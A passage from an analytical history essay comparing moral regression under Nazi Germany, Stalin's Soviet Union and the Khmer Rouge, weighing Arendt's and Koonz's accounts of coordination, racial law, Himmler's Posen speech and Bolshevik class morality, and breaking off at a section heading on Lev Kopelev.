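# Rapid moral regression after totalitarian seizures of power: Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and the Khmer Rouge

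## What is moral regression, and what happened in the three countries?

Moral regression is a change for the worse in what a society does, permits or believes right. The modern cases most often cited come from three dictatorships: Germany under Adolf Hitler and his National Socialist (Nazi) party from 1933 to 1945, the Soviet Union under Joseph Stalin from about 1928 to 1953, and Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, Pol Pot's communist movement, from 1975 to 1979. In each country large numbers of people carried out, assisted or put up with dispossession, deportation and mass killing, acts that most of them had grown up calling crimes. Historians agree on the broad facts but disagree about how deep the change went, especially about whether people came to think differently or only to act and talk differently.

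### Arendt's claim of an overnight collapse

Hannah Arendt (1906–1975), a German-Jewish political theorist who fled Germany in 1933, made the boldest statement about the speed of the change. In 1965 lectures at the New School in New York, she told her students that people her age had watched all established moral standards collapse almost overnight in Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Russia. *Moral Perplexities* (2012), a commentary on the lectures, quotes her famous remark that people had exchanged one set of values for another with hardly more trouble than a nation would have in changing its table manners. "Morality" comes from the Latin *mores*, customs, and Arendt suggested that for most people it had never been more than custom. She had already made the comparison in a March 1964 talk, reported by The Harvard Crimson, and in her essay of that year, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*,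 which The Montreal Review reprints.

Hannah Arendt's evidence came from people who were not committed Nazis. In the opening part of her essay, which Barmé (2019) republished in *Xu Zhangrun vs. Tsinghua University*, she recalls that her circle was disturbed by the behaviour "not of our enemies but of our friends". The storm troopers' brutality outraged them but did not disturb them morally, since nobody had expected better of such men. They also understood why people acted out of fear, because they knew that terror makes cowards of most people. They were shaken by "coordination" (*Gleichschaltung*), the process from 1933 in which the Nazis took over German associations, professions, schools and newspapers, or the members brought them into line unasked. Public figures in every field changed their opinions and dropped lifelong friends, out of what she saw as eagerness to be on the winning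 side of history.

A convinced Nazi who persecutes Jews is acting on his beliefs, so his conduct shows little about the strength of anybody else's morality. The people who coordinated themselves had ordinary morals and no new doctrine to replace them, and nobody was forcing them at gunpoint. If they abandoned those morals anyway, the morals had not been governing their conduct. This is the reasoning behind the statement in the lecture of 10 February 1965, reproduced on the quotation site WIST (2025), that the true moral issue arose with those who only coordinated themselves "and did not act out of conviction".

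In a 1974 interview, Arendt added that people fall into line with their neighbours, the majority, more than with their rulers. People who had refrained from killing because the code forbade it would kill once the code demanded it, though they found it hard. She also thought respectable society yielded first because its members had followed the rules out of habit and went on doing so when the rules changed. *Beyond Bluebeard* (Walsh, 2015) describes how she contrasted these conventional Germans with the few who never doubted that a crime remained a crime after the government had legalised it.

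Arendt counted Stalin's Russia among the collapses but judged the German one morally more extreme, because of what had happened to the law rather than the number of victims. In the 1965 lectures, she argued that Stalin was a criminal of an old-fashioned type. He denied what he did, and followers who knew of it excused it as a temporary means to a good end. By making excuses, they still acknowledged the old rule that such acts were wrong. In Germany, according to the 1964 essay, killing the innocent had itself become the rule, because Hitler's will had the force of law. Her best illustration is Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and whom an Israeli court tried in 1961. An Israeli military court had written that a soldier must disobey an order when its unlawfulness flies over it like a black flag. Eichmann wished to be a law-abiding citizen,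 and the orders that seemed plainly unlawful to him were those that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, gave in the autumn of 1944 to stop the deportations and dismantle the killing installations.

The contrast with Stalin is weaker than she claimed. The Nazi leadership never published an order to exterminate the Jews, and its officials used words such as "evacuation" to hide the killing. Stalin announced in a speech in December 1929 that the state would liquidate as a class the "kulaks", the peasants it labelled rich. Both governments publicly named the groups they considered enemies and concealed most of the deaths.

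Arendt's "overnight" describes the change in opinions in 1933, which she called a dress rehearsal for the breakdown during the war. She describes the path to that breakdown as a gradual sequence of anti-Jewish measures, each of which officials and the public accepted on the ground that refusing would make things worse. Her evidence is also narrower than her conclusion. She drew on the trials and on the conduct of people she knew, most of them educated. As the best proof that the whole people had accepted the new order, she offered a remark by Eichmann's lawyer, who had never joined the Nazi party, that the killing at Auschwitz had been "a medical matter". A remark by one lawyer defending his client sixteen years after the war is too little evidence for a claim about a whole people.

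Arendt also described what had changed in different ways. In 1965 she wrote that the people who fell into line with the Nazis lacked conviction, but in 1964 she had called their change of opinion "honest". *Mysteries of times of crisis* (2018) summarises *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) as arguing that Nazi ideology turned people uprooted by war and economic ruin into faithful believers. Yet in the 1964 essay she wrote that the murderers and their direct accomplices usually did not believe the racial doctrine. Each of these statements may be true of different people, but they cannot all describe "morality" in general, and sorting them out requires some definitions.

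### What can change, and for whom

Calling a change moral regression requires a stated standard, because the regimes themselves called it progress. *The Nazi Conscience*, by Koonz, shows that German racial theorists appealed to health, hygiene and civic improvement, and condemned selfishness. The ban on killing innocent people is a good standard for the three countries because people in all of them had professed it before the regimes took power, in Christian, Buddhist or secular terms. A society can get worse by that standard in its conduct, its public norms or its private convictions.

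Conduct is what people do, such as signing a deportation list, driving the lorry or buying confiscated furniture. A public norm is a rule that people expect others to follow and to enforce by approval, blame or punishment. A private conviction is what a person would call right if they had nothing to gain or lose by saying so. Each can change without the others. A clerk may type a deportation list while thinking it wicked, and a town may keep silent because each resident thinks the rest approve. The economist Timur Kuran calls the second situation preference falsification, which means misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social or political pressure.

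Arendt's comparison of a change in morality to a change in table manners fits public norms best. Williams (2007), in *Ethics and human relationality*, distinguishes several senses in which Arendt used "morality", including custom, which varies between peoples and ages, and conscience, a person's agreement with himself about what he can bear to have done. Customs can change quickly, since people follow them largely because others do. Whether consciences also changed is a separate question, and Arendt's answer was that most people had not been using theirs.

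A change in a moral rule is also different from a change in whom the rule protects. A person who comes to think that killing is permitted has adopted a new rule, while one who thinks that killing is wrong but that certain people do not count has kept the old rule and narrowed his moral circle. The moral circle is the set of beings to whom a person or society thinks moral duties are owed. One can tell which has changed by asking what the person would think if the victim came from his own group.

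Both distinctions appear in a recollection that Koonz reports. In 1940 Alfons Heck, a boy in the Hitler Youth, watched the Gestapo, the secret police, take away his best friend Heinz and the other Jews of his village. He thought, "What a misfortune Heinz is Jewish," not that it was terrible for policemen to arrest Jews. As an adult he said he had accepted the deportation as just.

Heck's conduct tells us next to nothing, since a child could not have stopped the Gestapo. Nor do we learn much about the public norm, because no other villager speaks in the story. What did change, if his memory is right, was a private conviction, and it changed in scope. He still cared about Heinz, and he could see that being taken away was a misfortune. But the rule that the police leave harmless people alone no longer covered anyone in the category "Jew", and his friend had turned out to belong to it. (It was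 deportation that he accepted as just; the story does not tell us what he would have said about murder.)

A woman across the street might say "good riddance" in the baker's shop because the baker's son is in the party, then tell her husband that night that it is a disgrace. Her conduct has changed and she is helping to sustain a new public norm, but her convictions are the same as in 1932. A policeman at the lorry might bear Jews no ill will and load Catholics just as readily if the order named them. He has adopted the rule that whatever the state orders is right, without shrinking the circle to exclude any particular group. In all these cases, a photograph of the street would show a family on a lorry and nobody objecting.

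Arendt and Koonz disagree about how Germans' morality changed. Arendt's typical German is close to the policeman, who replaced "thou shalt not kill" with its opposite because everyone else did. Koonz's Germans are closer to Heck. They kept the duty to treat others as they would wish to be treated, but learned from expert opinion and propaganda, in the six years from 1933, to leave Jews out of "others". Koonz's account better explains why so many other rules survived. Arendt herself observed that theft and bribery remained forbidden, and that cruelty troubled Eichmann's conscience but murder did not. This is easier to understand if Germans had kept their morality but narrowed the group it protected than if they had replaced it entirely. However, Heck's story is one man's memory of his boyhood, when he had been trained by the Hitler Youth, and it cannot show how common his reaction was.

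A small moral circle is regression only if it was once larger, and no society of the period included everyone in its circle. Koonz quotes L. Frank Baum, later the author of *The Wizard of Oz*, calling in a South Dakota newspaper for the total annihilation of the remaining American Indians. In her view, Germany was different because it expelled assimilated fellow citizens in peacetime. To show that these citizens had been inside the circle, she cites a comparison of the popular press in Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Romania, which found Germans among the least antisemitic before 1933. Newspapers show what editors were willing to print, so this is better evidence about public norms than about readers' private feelings.

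### "Totalitarian"

The usual name for all three regimes is "totalitarian". *Hannah Arendt, Totalitarianism, and the Social Sciences* traces the word to May 1923, when the Italian politician Giovanni Amendola used it to condemn Fascist ambitions to monopolise power. At its simplest, it means a regime that accepts no legal limits, rival parties or independent associations and tries to remake human beings. In the 1964 essay, Arendt wrote that an ordinary dictatorship persecutes its opponents and may leave private life alone, whereas a totalitarian one controls everything down to sports journalism and kills people who are innocent even from its own point of view. Many historians distrust the word because it groups a movement for racial mastery with a movement for a classless brotherhood of man. The political scientist Carl Friedrich insisted early on that "basically alike" does not mean "wholly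 alike", but Cold War polemic seldom kept to that distinction. The word also suggests a degree of control that no government achieved. Archives opened since then are full of rival agencies, improvised policy and subjects who dodged, bargained and denounced one another for private reasons. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Arendt's reply was that analysts had missed the danger of such regimes because they looked for sensible interests behind them. The word adequately describes what these regimes wanted to achieve, but using it to describe what people thought assumes that the regimes succeeded.

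### The three cases side by side

| | Takeover or consolidation | Time until mass killing | Deaths (scholarly ranges) | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nazi Germany | Hitler becomes chancellor, 30 January 1933 | Over 6 years to the murder of disabled patients and Polish elites (1939); over 8 to the mass shooting of Jews (1941) | About 6 million Jews; roughly 11 to 17 million civilians and prisoners of war in all | Military defeat and occupation, May 1945 |
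| Soviet Union under Stalin | Stalin defeats his last rivals in the party, 1928–29 | About 2 years to lethal deportations of peasants (1930); 3 to 5 to mass famine; 8 to 9 to the mass executions of 1937–38 | About 6 to 9 million on narrower counts; up to about 20 million on broader and older ones | Stalin's death, March 1953; the party ruled until 1991 |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | Capture of Phnom Penh, 17 April 1975 | Days to weeks | About 1.5 to 2.2 million, of nearly 8 million people | Vietnamese invasion, January 1979 |

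The ranges are wide mainly because historians count different things. For Stalin, the hardest question is how to count the famine of the early 1930s, which killed more than five million people. Counting only deaths that the leadership intended or could foresee gives a much lower total than counting every excess death of the period. Some of the highest figures also date from before the Soviet archives opened. Recorded executions for 1937 and 1938 alone total about 680,000. In Cambodia, by most estimates, starvation, disease and overwork killed at least as many people as execution did, and the total remains uncertain because there was no reliable census before 1975.

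The column of intervals shows when each leadership had the will and the means to kill. It does not show how long a people's morals take to give way, because it does not date changes in public norms, let alone in convictions. In Cambodia the killing began before the new rulers could have changed the mind of anyone in the capital. The soldiers who did it came out of a five-year civil war, and whatever had changed in them had changed earlier, in the army and in the districts the movement already held. In Germany the interval is long partly because the killing did not start until the war.

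The Soviet case also fits the phrase "after a seizure of power" less well than the others. The Bolsheviks took power in 1917 and had fought a civil war, run a campaign of terror and governed through a famine before Stalin had control. The radicalisation that began around 1928 took place inside a dictatorship already ten years old, among people whose sense of what a government may do to its subjects had already been shaped by these events. Germany in January 1933 is therefore a better starting point for studying how fast ordinary morality can fail. Cambodia offers a test that Arendt never made, because she died in December 1975, less than eight months after the fall of Phnom Penh.

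## How did Nazi Germany change what people treated as right?

By 1932 German Jews had held the same legal rights as other citizens for about sixty years. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Jews in Prewar Germany* puts the Jewish population at about 525,000, less than one percent of the country's total. Most were middle class, spoke German at home and thought of themselves as Germans. Koonz adds that universities admitted them without quotas and that no census had ever collected data on ethnicity. The state could not have identified the additional 200,000 or 300,000 citizens of Jewish descent.

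Dislike of Jews was common too, but it varied from place to place. Many student clubs refused Jewish members, and the upper officer corps and the diplomatic service took almost none. About 70 percent of Jews lived in large cities, while half of other Germans lived in towns of fewer than 10,000 people, so many Germans probably had little contact with Jews. Some small towns had become dangerous for Jews before Hitler took office. *Between Acceptance, Exceptionalism and Continuity* (Roseman, 2009), a review of research on German Jews, describes the historian Michael Wildt's work on the files of the main Jewish defence association, which declared a state of emergency in Pomerania, in the north-east, before 1933. Yet the republic protected religious minorities until its last years, and Germans who openly despised Jews could not expect the state to help rob them.

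### Emergency powers and coordination

On 27 February 1933 a fire gutted the Reichstag, the parliament building in Berlin. The next day President Paul von Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended freedom of speech, of the press and of assembly and let the police hold people without charge. On 23 March the deputies passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. It allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament, even laws that broke the constitution. Only the Social Democrats voted against it, since the Communist deputies were in prison or in hiding. Six days later the cabinet used its new power to introduce the death penalty for arson retroactively. In January 1934 the state beheaded Marinus van der Lubbe, a Dutchman convicted of starting the fire.

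Arrest without trial became ordinary within weeks, at first mainly for Communists and Social Democrats. Less visibly, the Enabling Act removed the law's limits on the government and made law whatever the government decided. The people Arendt described, who followed rules out of habit, could now support persecution without changing any of their opinions.

Coordination brought the new rules into private life. Clubs and professional bodies elected Nazi chairmen and adopted "Aryan paragraphs", which limited membership to "Aryans", the Nazi term for people without Jewish ancestry. Koonz describes how Jewish Germans in these months received polite letters asking them to give up memberships, had questions ignored by shop assistants, and met silence when they walked into their usual cafés. Well-meaning friends suggested they might be happier in Palestine. A club secretary who wrote such a letter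 used no violence and broke no law, and he may have thought he was sparing everyone a scene.

Sebastian Haffner, in *Defying Hitler*, a memoir he wrote in exile in 1939, recalls how quickly a person could give way. He was a trainee in the Berlin courts who despised the Nazis. On 31 March 1933 he was reading in the library of the Prussian high court when storm troopers came to throw out the Jews. One of them asked whether he was an Aryan, and he said yes before he thought about it. The answer was true and harmed nobody, but a moment later he was ashamed because he had accepted that ancestry decided who might sit in a law library. *Reflections on Daily Life in a Police State (1939)*, another passage of the memoir, describes that evening, when he took his Jewish girlfriend to a cabaret where the comedian Werner Fink joked about concentration camps. A few entertainers had held out after a court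 with centuries of tradition gave in. Haffner also remembered that the cinemas and dance halls stayed full.

### The boycott and the civil service law

Storm troopers had been attacking Jews for weeks by then. Facing History and Ourselves' *Targeting Jews (Abridged)* records that on 9 March they imprisoned dozens of Jewish immigrants in Berlin and assaulted Jewish lawyers and judges in Breslau. Hermann Beck (2022), in *Before the Holocaust*, rejects the usual view that violence grew slowly from 1933 to a first peak in 1938. The German establishment did not object at this point. A review of Beck's book, *The road to Auschwitz* in Engelsberg Ideas, considers what might have happened if the establishment had objected while the new government was still insecure.

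On Saturday 1 April the party held a national boycott of Jewish shops, doctors and lawyers. Storm troopers and Hitler Youth stood outside the shops, painted stars on the windows and threatened customers. According to the Holocaust Museum's *The Boycott of Jewish-owned Businesses*, some Germans joined in or enjoyed watching, others stayed at home, and a notable number deliberately shopped in Jewish stores. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *The Via Dolorosa of German Jewry* mentions people on the political right among these defiant customers. But a newspaper report of 3 April, now in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand, described the boycott as effective because few shoppers would risk appearing in a cinema newsreel as customers of a Jew. People who stayed away may therefore have agreed with the boycott or been afraid of being filmed. Some of those who defied it did so because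 they disliked the disorder, not for the Jews' sake. The party never held another national boycott.

The government turned to personnel rules instead. The civil service law of 7 April 1933 forced officials of "non-Aryan" descent, meaning anyone with at least one Jewish grandparent, to retire. This included teachers and professors. Hindenburg obtained an exemption for front-line veterans, which lapsed after his death. Similar laws for lawyers and doctors followed within weeks. According to the broadcaster DW, most other Germans were as indifferent to the law as they had been to the boycott.

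The law worked better than the boycott partly because the public had to do so little. On 1 April, shoppers had to decide whether to walk past a man in uniform into a Jewish-owned shop, but they had no part in it when a Jewish judge received a letter of retirement. His colleagues collected their grandparents' baptismal certificates for the personnel office, which now checked ancestry as a matter of routine, and one of them got his post.

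### Street violence, the Nuremberg Laws and the 1938 pogrom

In the spring of 1935 attacks on Jews increased sharply. Party members accused couples of "race defilement", meaning sexual relations between Jews and Aryans, and paraded them through the streets with placards round their necks. According to Roseman's summary of Wildt's research, thousands of people out of uniform took part, and women with children in their arms stood by and grinned. The police usually came late. They took the victim away and almost never punished the attackers.

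Reports that Social Democrats smuggled out to their exiled party in the same year, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *German Public Opinion*, give a different picture. After someone stoned a Jewish shop, a large crowd gathered and complained about vandalism. Under threats from the party, publicans put up signs saying that Jews were unwelcome, but many hung them where few people would see them. When a regular customer found one, the manageress apologised and told him to stay. The informants thought that most people ignored the campaign, though some had become fanatical and were denouncing neighbours. Socialists had reason to look for signs of resistance, and photographs of a parade show only the people who came to it, so neither source shows how common either attitude was. Still, the manageress had put up the sign despite her apology. Roseman judges that the Nazis "rapidly altered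 the shared sense of what could be said and done", whatever people's initial sympathies. This change in public norms is better documented than any change in private conviction.

The Nuremberg Laws of 15 September 1935 wrote the parades' message into law. They reserved full citizenship for people of "German or related blood", banned marriage and sex between them and Jews, and forbade Jewish households to employ German maids under 45. A later decree classed anyone with three or four Jewish grandparents as a Jew, along with some people who had two. Since nobody could identify Jewish blood, officials counted as Jewish any grandparent who had belonged to a Jewish congregation. The laws offered persecution without disorder to people who had disliked the stone-throwing. They also required registrars, employers and engaged couples to apply the racial rules themselves.

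On 9–10 November 1938 party members burned synagogues across the country, wrecked thousands of Jewish shops and killed at least 91 people, while the police sent about 30,000 Jewish men to concentration camps. Many Germans took part, but disapproval was also widespread. The government then fined the Jews a billion marks for the damage and banned them from running most businesses. According to Koonz, many Germans had by this time come to think that Jews did not deserve physical mistreatment but should have less part in civil society. Someone with that view could be appalled by the violence but accept the decrees that followed. The rulings of the party's supreme court show how far the norm had shifted inside the movement. The court excused most of the members who had killed Jews that night on the grounds that they had misread their orders, but it expelled those who had sexually assaulted Jewish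 women and handed them over for prosecution.

### From exclusion to killing

Disabled patients, many of them Aryan by the regime's own definition, were the first people it killed systematically. Doctors had already been taking part in compulsory sterilisation under a law of July 1933, and special courts eventually ordered it for about 400,000 people. In October 1939 Hitler signed a note authorising selected doctors to grant a "mercy death" to the incurably ill, and backdated it to the first day of the war. Asylums filled in forms on their patients, and medical assessors in Berlin marked the forms, usually without seeing the patients. Staff gassed about 70,000 people at six centres before August 1941, when Hitler halted that part of the programme after protests. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and injection.

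Hitler never turned the note into a published law, and the staff sent families letters that gave false causes of death. A group of doctors had come to see killing their patients as a medical task, but the regime did not trust the public to agree.

The mass killing of Jews began in June 1941 with the invasion of the Soviet Union. SS units and police battalions shot Jewish men at first, and from August whole communities. In September they shot 33,771 people in two days outside Kyiv. Historians still dispute why the policemen took part. In December the SS began killing Jews with engine exhaust in sealed vans at Chelmno, and in 1942 men from the programme that had killed disabled people helped to run the new death camps in occupied Poland. The government deported Jews from Germany openly. *Antisemitism, Everyday Life, and the Devastation of Public Morals in Nazi Germany* (Cary, 2002) cites the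 historian David Bankier's finding that deportations often took place in broad daylight while newspapers announced that Germany would be clear of Jews by spring 1942. By then Germans had shown that they would tolerate deportation, and the government never openly asked them to accept murder.

### Koonz's argument

Claudia Koonz begins *The Nazi Conscience* with two explanations that she thinks are insufficient, terror and hate propaganda. The Gestapo was small. Cary reports an estimate of 7,000 officials in 1937, in a country of more than 65 million. Germans without Jewish ancestors or Marxist connections had considerable room to avoid measures they disliked, and those who stayed loyal to Jewish friends usually escaped harsh punishment. As for propaganda, only two comedies and one historical drama were openly antisemitic among the roughly 2,000 films that Joseph Goebbels's propaganda ministry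 approved between 1933 and 1939. Hitler said little about race to general audiences in these years, and Koonz thinks he knew that they found ranting about Jews distasteful.

In her view the regime won people over with an appealing morality. It praised sacrifice for the *Volk*, the ethnic community, at a time when the Depression had made such appeals common in many countries. A catechism that Goebbels wrote for party speakers gave as the first commandment to love Germany above all else "and your ethnic comrade as your self". Koonz identifies four assumptions behind this outlook:

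- A people is like an organism, which can sicken and die.
- Each people has its own values, and no universal ones exist.
- A stronger people may harm the inhabitants of land it conquers.
- A government may strip assimilated citizens of legal protection because of their ancestry.

She finds counterparts abroad for all but the last. In 1933, a German could accept the first three without believing anything a well-read Frenchman or American would have found bizarre.

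Respectable people made the case for the fourth. Walter Gross, a 29-year-old physician, ran the party's Office of Racial Politics, which presented ethnic pride and racial fear as knowledge. Academics with no Nazi past lent their names, among them the philosopher Martin Heidegger, the theologian Gerhard Kittel and the legal theorist Carl Schmitt. A schoolteacher who would have laughed at a storm trooper's pamphlet might take a professor seriously. No researcher found a biological mark that distinguished Jews from other Germans, so historians and social scientists took over the work and portrayed Jews as a moral danger in footnoted studies. Koonz says the Golden Rule in effect became "do unto others as you imagine they have done unto you", which made persecution look like self-defence. *Nazi Morals*, a review in the Washington Examiner, quotes her conclusion that even Germans who objected to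 parts of Nazism came to accept a racial ranking of human worth.

According to a library catalogue summary, Koonz's book deals more with how this public culture was made than with how people received it in private. Letters that people in Eisenach, mostly outside the party, sent to Nazi offices in 1939–40 give some evidence of the response. The historian John Connelly, whose study Cary discusses, found that the writers claimed scarce goods as members of the racial community, often with what reads as real indignation. But they were asking for something, so they had good reason to use the official language.

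### Classrooms, youth groups and courts

A law of April 1933 limited Jewish children to 1.5 percent of new pupils in higher schools, and in November 1938 the state expelled those who remained in German schools. From September 1933, Prussian schools had to teach heredity and race to final-year pupils. Ordinary subjects also included the new material. In one arithmetic exercise, pupils calculated how many family homes the state could build for the price of an asylum. Even children who hated nobody were weighing patients against housing when they did this exercise.

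The Hitler Youth grew from about 100,000 members at the start of 1933 to more than five million by the end of 1936, and the government made service compulsory in 1939. Wildt found that after 1934 its members increasingly took over from storm troopers in attacks on Jews. Haffner explains the appeal of such groups from his own stay in a training camp for young lawyers, where he wore a swastika armband and told himself that refusing would be a pointless gesture. He enjoyed the shared parcels, the pranks and the trust. He also thought that comradeship replaced conscience, because a man felt absolved as long as he did what everyone else did.

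Nazi Germany abolished the rule that courts may punish people only under an existing law. In the summer of 1934 Hitler had the leaders of the storm troopers and other opponents shot without trial, and the cabinet declared the killings lawful afterwards. Schmitt defended the killings in a law journal article called "The Führer Protects the Law". From 1935 judges could punish an act that no statute covered if "healthy popular feeling" demanded it. Some judges went well beyond what the government required. In 1942 a court in Nuremberg tried Leo Katzenberger, an elderly Jewish merchant, for "race defilement" over an alleged affair with a younger non-Jewish woman, which both denied. The offence carried only a prison sentence, so the judge combined it with a wartime decree against crimes committed under cover of the blackout and sentenced him to death.

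### Himmler at Posen

On 4 October 1943, when most victims of the Holocaust were already dead, Heinrich Himmler spoke to senior SS officers in Posen, in occupied Poland. In the excerpt that Yad Vashem, the Israeli Holocaust memorial, publishes as *From a Speech by Himmler before Senior SS Officers in Poznan*, he spoke openly of "the extermination of the Jewish people". He said that his men had seen hundreds of corpses side by side and, apart from cases of human weakness, had "stayed decent". He claimed that they had a moral right and a duty to their people to kill, but no right to take a fur, a watch or a cigarette for themselves. SS men who had done so, he said, would die for it.

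In another part of the speech, in *Excerpt from Himmler's Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen (October 4, 1943)*, Himmler said that decency was owed to "members of our own blood" and nobody else. If 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch, he said, he cared only whether they finished it. He called an officer who objected that such work was inhuman a murderer, because German soldiers would die without the ditch. He added that Germans, who treated animals decently, would also treat these "human animals" decently. Himmler kept the words "murderer" and "decent" and the condemnation that went with them, but applied them only within one group, which is the pattern Koonz describes.

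The speech is weaker evidence of what Himmler's listeners felt. He was talking to accomplices in the middle of a losing war, and had good reason to flatter them and bind them to him. Theft from victims was also far more common in the SS than he admitted. Two of his remarks suggest that the new morality had not spread as widely as he wished. He complained that all 80 million Germans approved of exterminating the Jews, but that each then wanted an exception for his "one decent Jew". He also told the officers that they would never speak about the killing in public, even though he called it a page of glory.

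### Was it older antisemitism?

Some historians think the Nazis had little to change, because Germans had hated Jews for centuries. Daniel Goldhagen made the best-known version of this claim in the 1990s. Helmut Walser Smith has offered a more careful one, which Roseman examines. Smith counts some 257 anti-Jewish incidents in Germany between 1819 and 1866, two-thirds of them in 1848, and traces the rioters' rituals to local pilgrimages and chronicles that celebrated the killing of Jews. The historian Shulamit Volkov has argued that from the 1880s antisemitism also marked a shared identity on the German right, even for people who did not much care about Jews.

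Koonz replies that the timing is wrong. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.4 percent in mid-1932, but in her reading of the evidence, antisemitism did little to attract these voters, who wanted order, work and protection from communism. German attitudes moved away from those of other Western countries only after the takeover, so that Germans "became antisemites because they were Nazis". She similarly objects that historians who look mainly to conditions at the front pass over the years from 1933 to 1939, when future soldiers "underwent mental training" (quoted in Lorenzo, 2010, *Nazi conscience 3*).

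Her point about the vote is weaker than she suggests. Even if antisemitism did not draw people to the party, more than a third of voters were willing to choose a movement that had promised since 1920 to deprive Jews of citizenship. Their prejudice may have been mild, but it was enough for them to tolerate harm to Jews. The comparison with other countries is harder for her opponents to answer. Smith's own evidence shows that the worst anti-Jewish violence around 1900 took place in the Russian Empire, and that Germany saw no significant case between 1900 and the First World War. An old hatred that was at least as strong elsewhere cannot by itself explain why it was the German state that set out to kill every Jew in Europe.

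Inherited antisemitism probably explains more about 1933 than about 1941. The historian Jeffrey Herf accepts that it may account for much of the persecution of the 1930s, but thinks mass murder required the further belief that a world Jewish conspiracy was waging war on Germany. Roseman, who also reviews Herf's work, doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. The press campaign for the conspiracy theory also peaked too late to have persuaded anyone to begin the killing, since a large part of Europe's Jews were already dead by its height in 1943.

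The clearest sign of a break in 1933 comes from the long German dispute over kosher slaughter and circumcision, studied by Robin Judd, another historian in Roseman's review. For decades, Jewish communities had defended these practices by appealing to their right to religious freedom, and many Christians had supported them. Judd found no recorded case of a Jewish community making that argument after 1933.

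## How did Stalin's rule change what Soviet citizens treated as right?

In October 1920 the Bolshevik leader Vladimir Lenin gave a speech to the Young Communist League, *The Tasks of the Youth Leagues*. Lenin (1920) answered opponents who accused the communists of having no morals by saying that communist morality was "entirely subordinated to the interests of the proletariat's class struggle". He rejected rules that came from God or claimed to bind every class alike, because he thought landowners and priests used them to keep workers obedient. He considered conduct moral if it helped to destroy the old society and unite working people in building a new one.

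Lenin's main example was a peasant with more grain than he and his animals need. If the peasant keeps the surplus while others go without bread, expecting hunger to push up the price, he has become an exploiter. Lenin was relying on a feeling older than Marxism, that it is wicked to profit from hunger, and directing it at anyone who held back grain. Much of the rest of the speech was about ordinary community service. He told the delegates to teach people to read, dig vegetable gardens, inspect houses for hygiene and help distribute food, and he complained that the old society had cared nothing for the aged and the sick. A sixteen-year-old in the audience could have thought Lenin was asking him to be less selfish.

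The party theorist Nikolai Bukharin gave the league similar advice two years later. In *Bringing Up The Young Generation* (1922), he wanted practical rules of behaviour instead of "moral sermons", along with comradeship and an instinctive hostility to class enemies. In a passage printed by Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, he called bourgeois morality a fetish because it demanded obedience to an authority that gave no reasons. Within ten years young communists were obeying a party whose reasons they could not question, and which had Bukharin shot in 1938.

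### Trotsky's defence

Leon Trotsky, who had commanded the Red Army before losing the struggle for power to Stalin, defended this ethics at length from exile in 1938. According to New Politics, he was answering former allies on the left who asked about his responsibility for crushing the 1921 sailors' revolt at the Kronstadt naval base, and whether that repression helped explain Stalin. Trotsky granted that every society needs some elementary moral rules, but in a passage reprinted in The Militant he called their reach "extremely limited and unstable" and held that civil war destroys all moral ties between the hostile classes.

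The hardest case for Trotsky to defend was his own 1919 decree, which made hostages of army commanders' relatives to deter the commanders from treason. When Stalin later arrested and shot the children of his opponents, a German émigré paper called both practices barbarism. In *Their Morals and Ours*, Trotsky took full responsibility for the decree, claimed that it had led to hardly any executions, and denied that the cases were alike. He wrote that a slave who uses violence to break his chains is not the moral equal of an owner who uses violence to fasten them. He argued that the decree served a revolution of the oppressed, whereas Stalin's arrests served a new privileged class.

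In an extract that Workers Vanguard reprints, Trotsky did rule out means that turn workers against one another, try to make the masses happy without their taking part, or teach them to worship leaders. These limits would condemn a good deal of what Stalin did, but they would not protect an officer's wife whose arrest really would help the revolution. They also depend on the judgement of whoever decides which side a person is on, as Trotsky had reason to know. He complained that the American socialist Norman Thomas had said the Trotskyists were "objectively" helping Franco, the leader of the Spanish nationalists, which meant that their actual intentions did not matter.

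Trotsky insisted that Stalin's frame-ups owed nothing to Bolshevik ideas about morality. Victor Serge, a novelist who served the revolution and later criticized it, disagreed. The translator's note to Serge's *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours*, written in 1940, highlights his admission that the germs of Stalinism were already present in the party's heroic period. Serge has the better case. Although Stalin's police needed different victims and many more lies, Trotsky had already defended punishing people for their family ties.

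The abstract of the article *Leonard Schapiro and the Russian Revolutions* claims that Lenin's young listeners in 1920 learned his lesson on ethics well and took it into Stalin's party and police. Some must have done so, but most Soviet citizens were peasants who never read Lenin's views on it. They encountered the doctrine as labels that officials attached to them and their neighbours.

### How a neighbour became a "kulak"

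"Kulak" means "fist", and villagers had long used the word for a grasping moneylender or trader. The Bolsheviks used it for peasants who lived off the labour of others. Few such people remained by the late 1920s, because the revolution had divided up the big farms. *Ukrainian Famine* (2021), a reposted talk, says about two million peasants had held some seventy acres each and the communists had removed all of them by 1919. That is probably too sweeping, since some families prospered again in the 1920s. Still, a "kulak" of 1929 might own two cows and hire a labourer at harvest.

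At the end of January 1930 the party leadership divided kulaks into three groups. The police were to shoot or imprison the supposedly dangerous ones, deport a second group to remote regions and move the rest to poor land nearby. Each region received target numbers. Village meetings and brigades of activists chose people to meet these targets and listed each family's belongings, down to the pillows. Poor neighbours often got the house or the clothes. The police deported about 1.8 million people in 1930 and 1931, and hundreds of thousands died in the settlements. Many villages resisted, some with weapons.

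Officials never defined "kulak" in a way that let a villager prove he was not one, whereas in Nazi Germany a person could at least look up his grandparents in a parish register. A poor peasant who objected to a deportation did not fit the economic description of a kulak, so activists called him a *podkulachnik*, a kulak's henchman. The safest way for a villager to show that he was not a class enemy was to help expel someone who had been labelled one.

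Children inherited the kulak label. Schools and employers asked about social origin, and kulaks' children sometimes renounced their parents in a newspaper to keep their place at school or work. The language used about kulaks also made them sound like parasites. In *The deliberate starvation of millions in Ukraine*, Snyder quotes one of the city activists whom Stalin sent to extract grain, who said they had realised they could not live "on the same earth as these bloodsuckers". Villagers who would not have robbed a neighbour could help to confiscate his property once he was seen as a bloodsucker and the village meeting had voted for it.

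### Lev Kopelev and the grain

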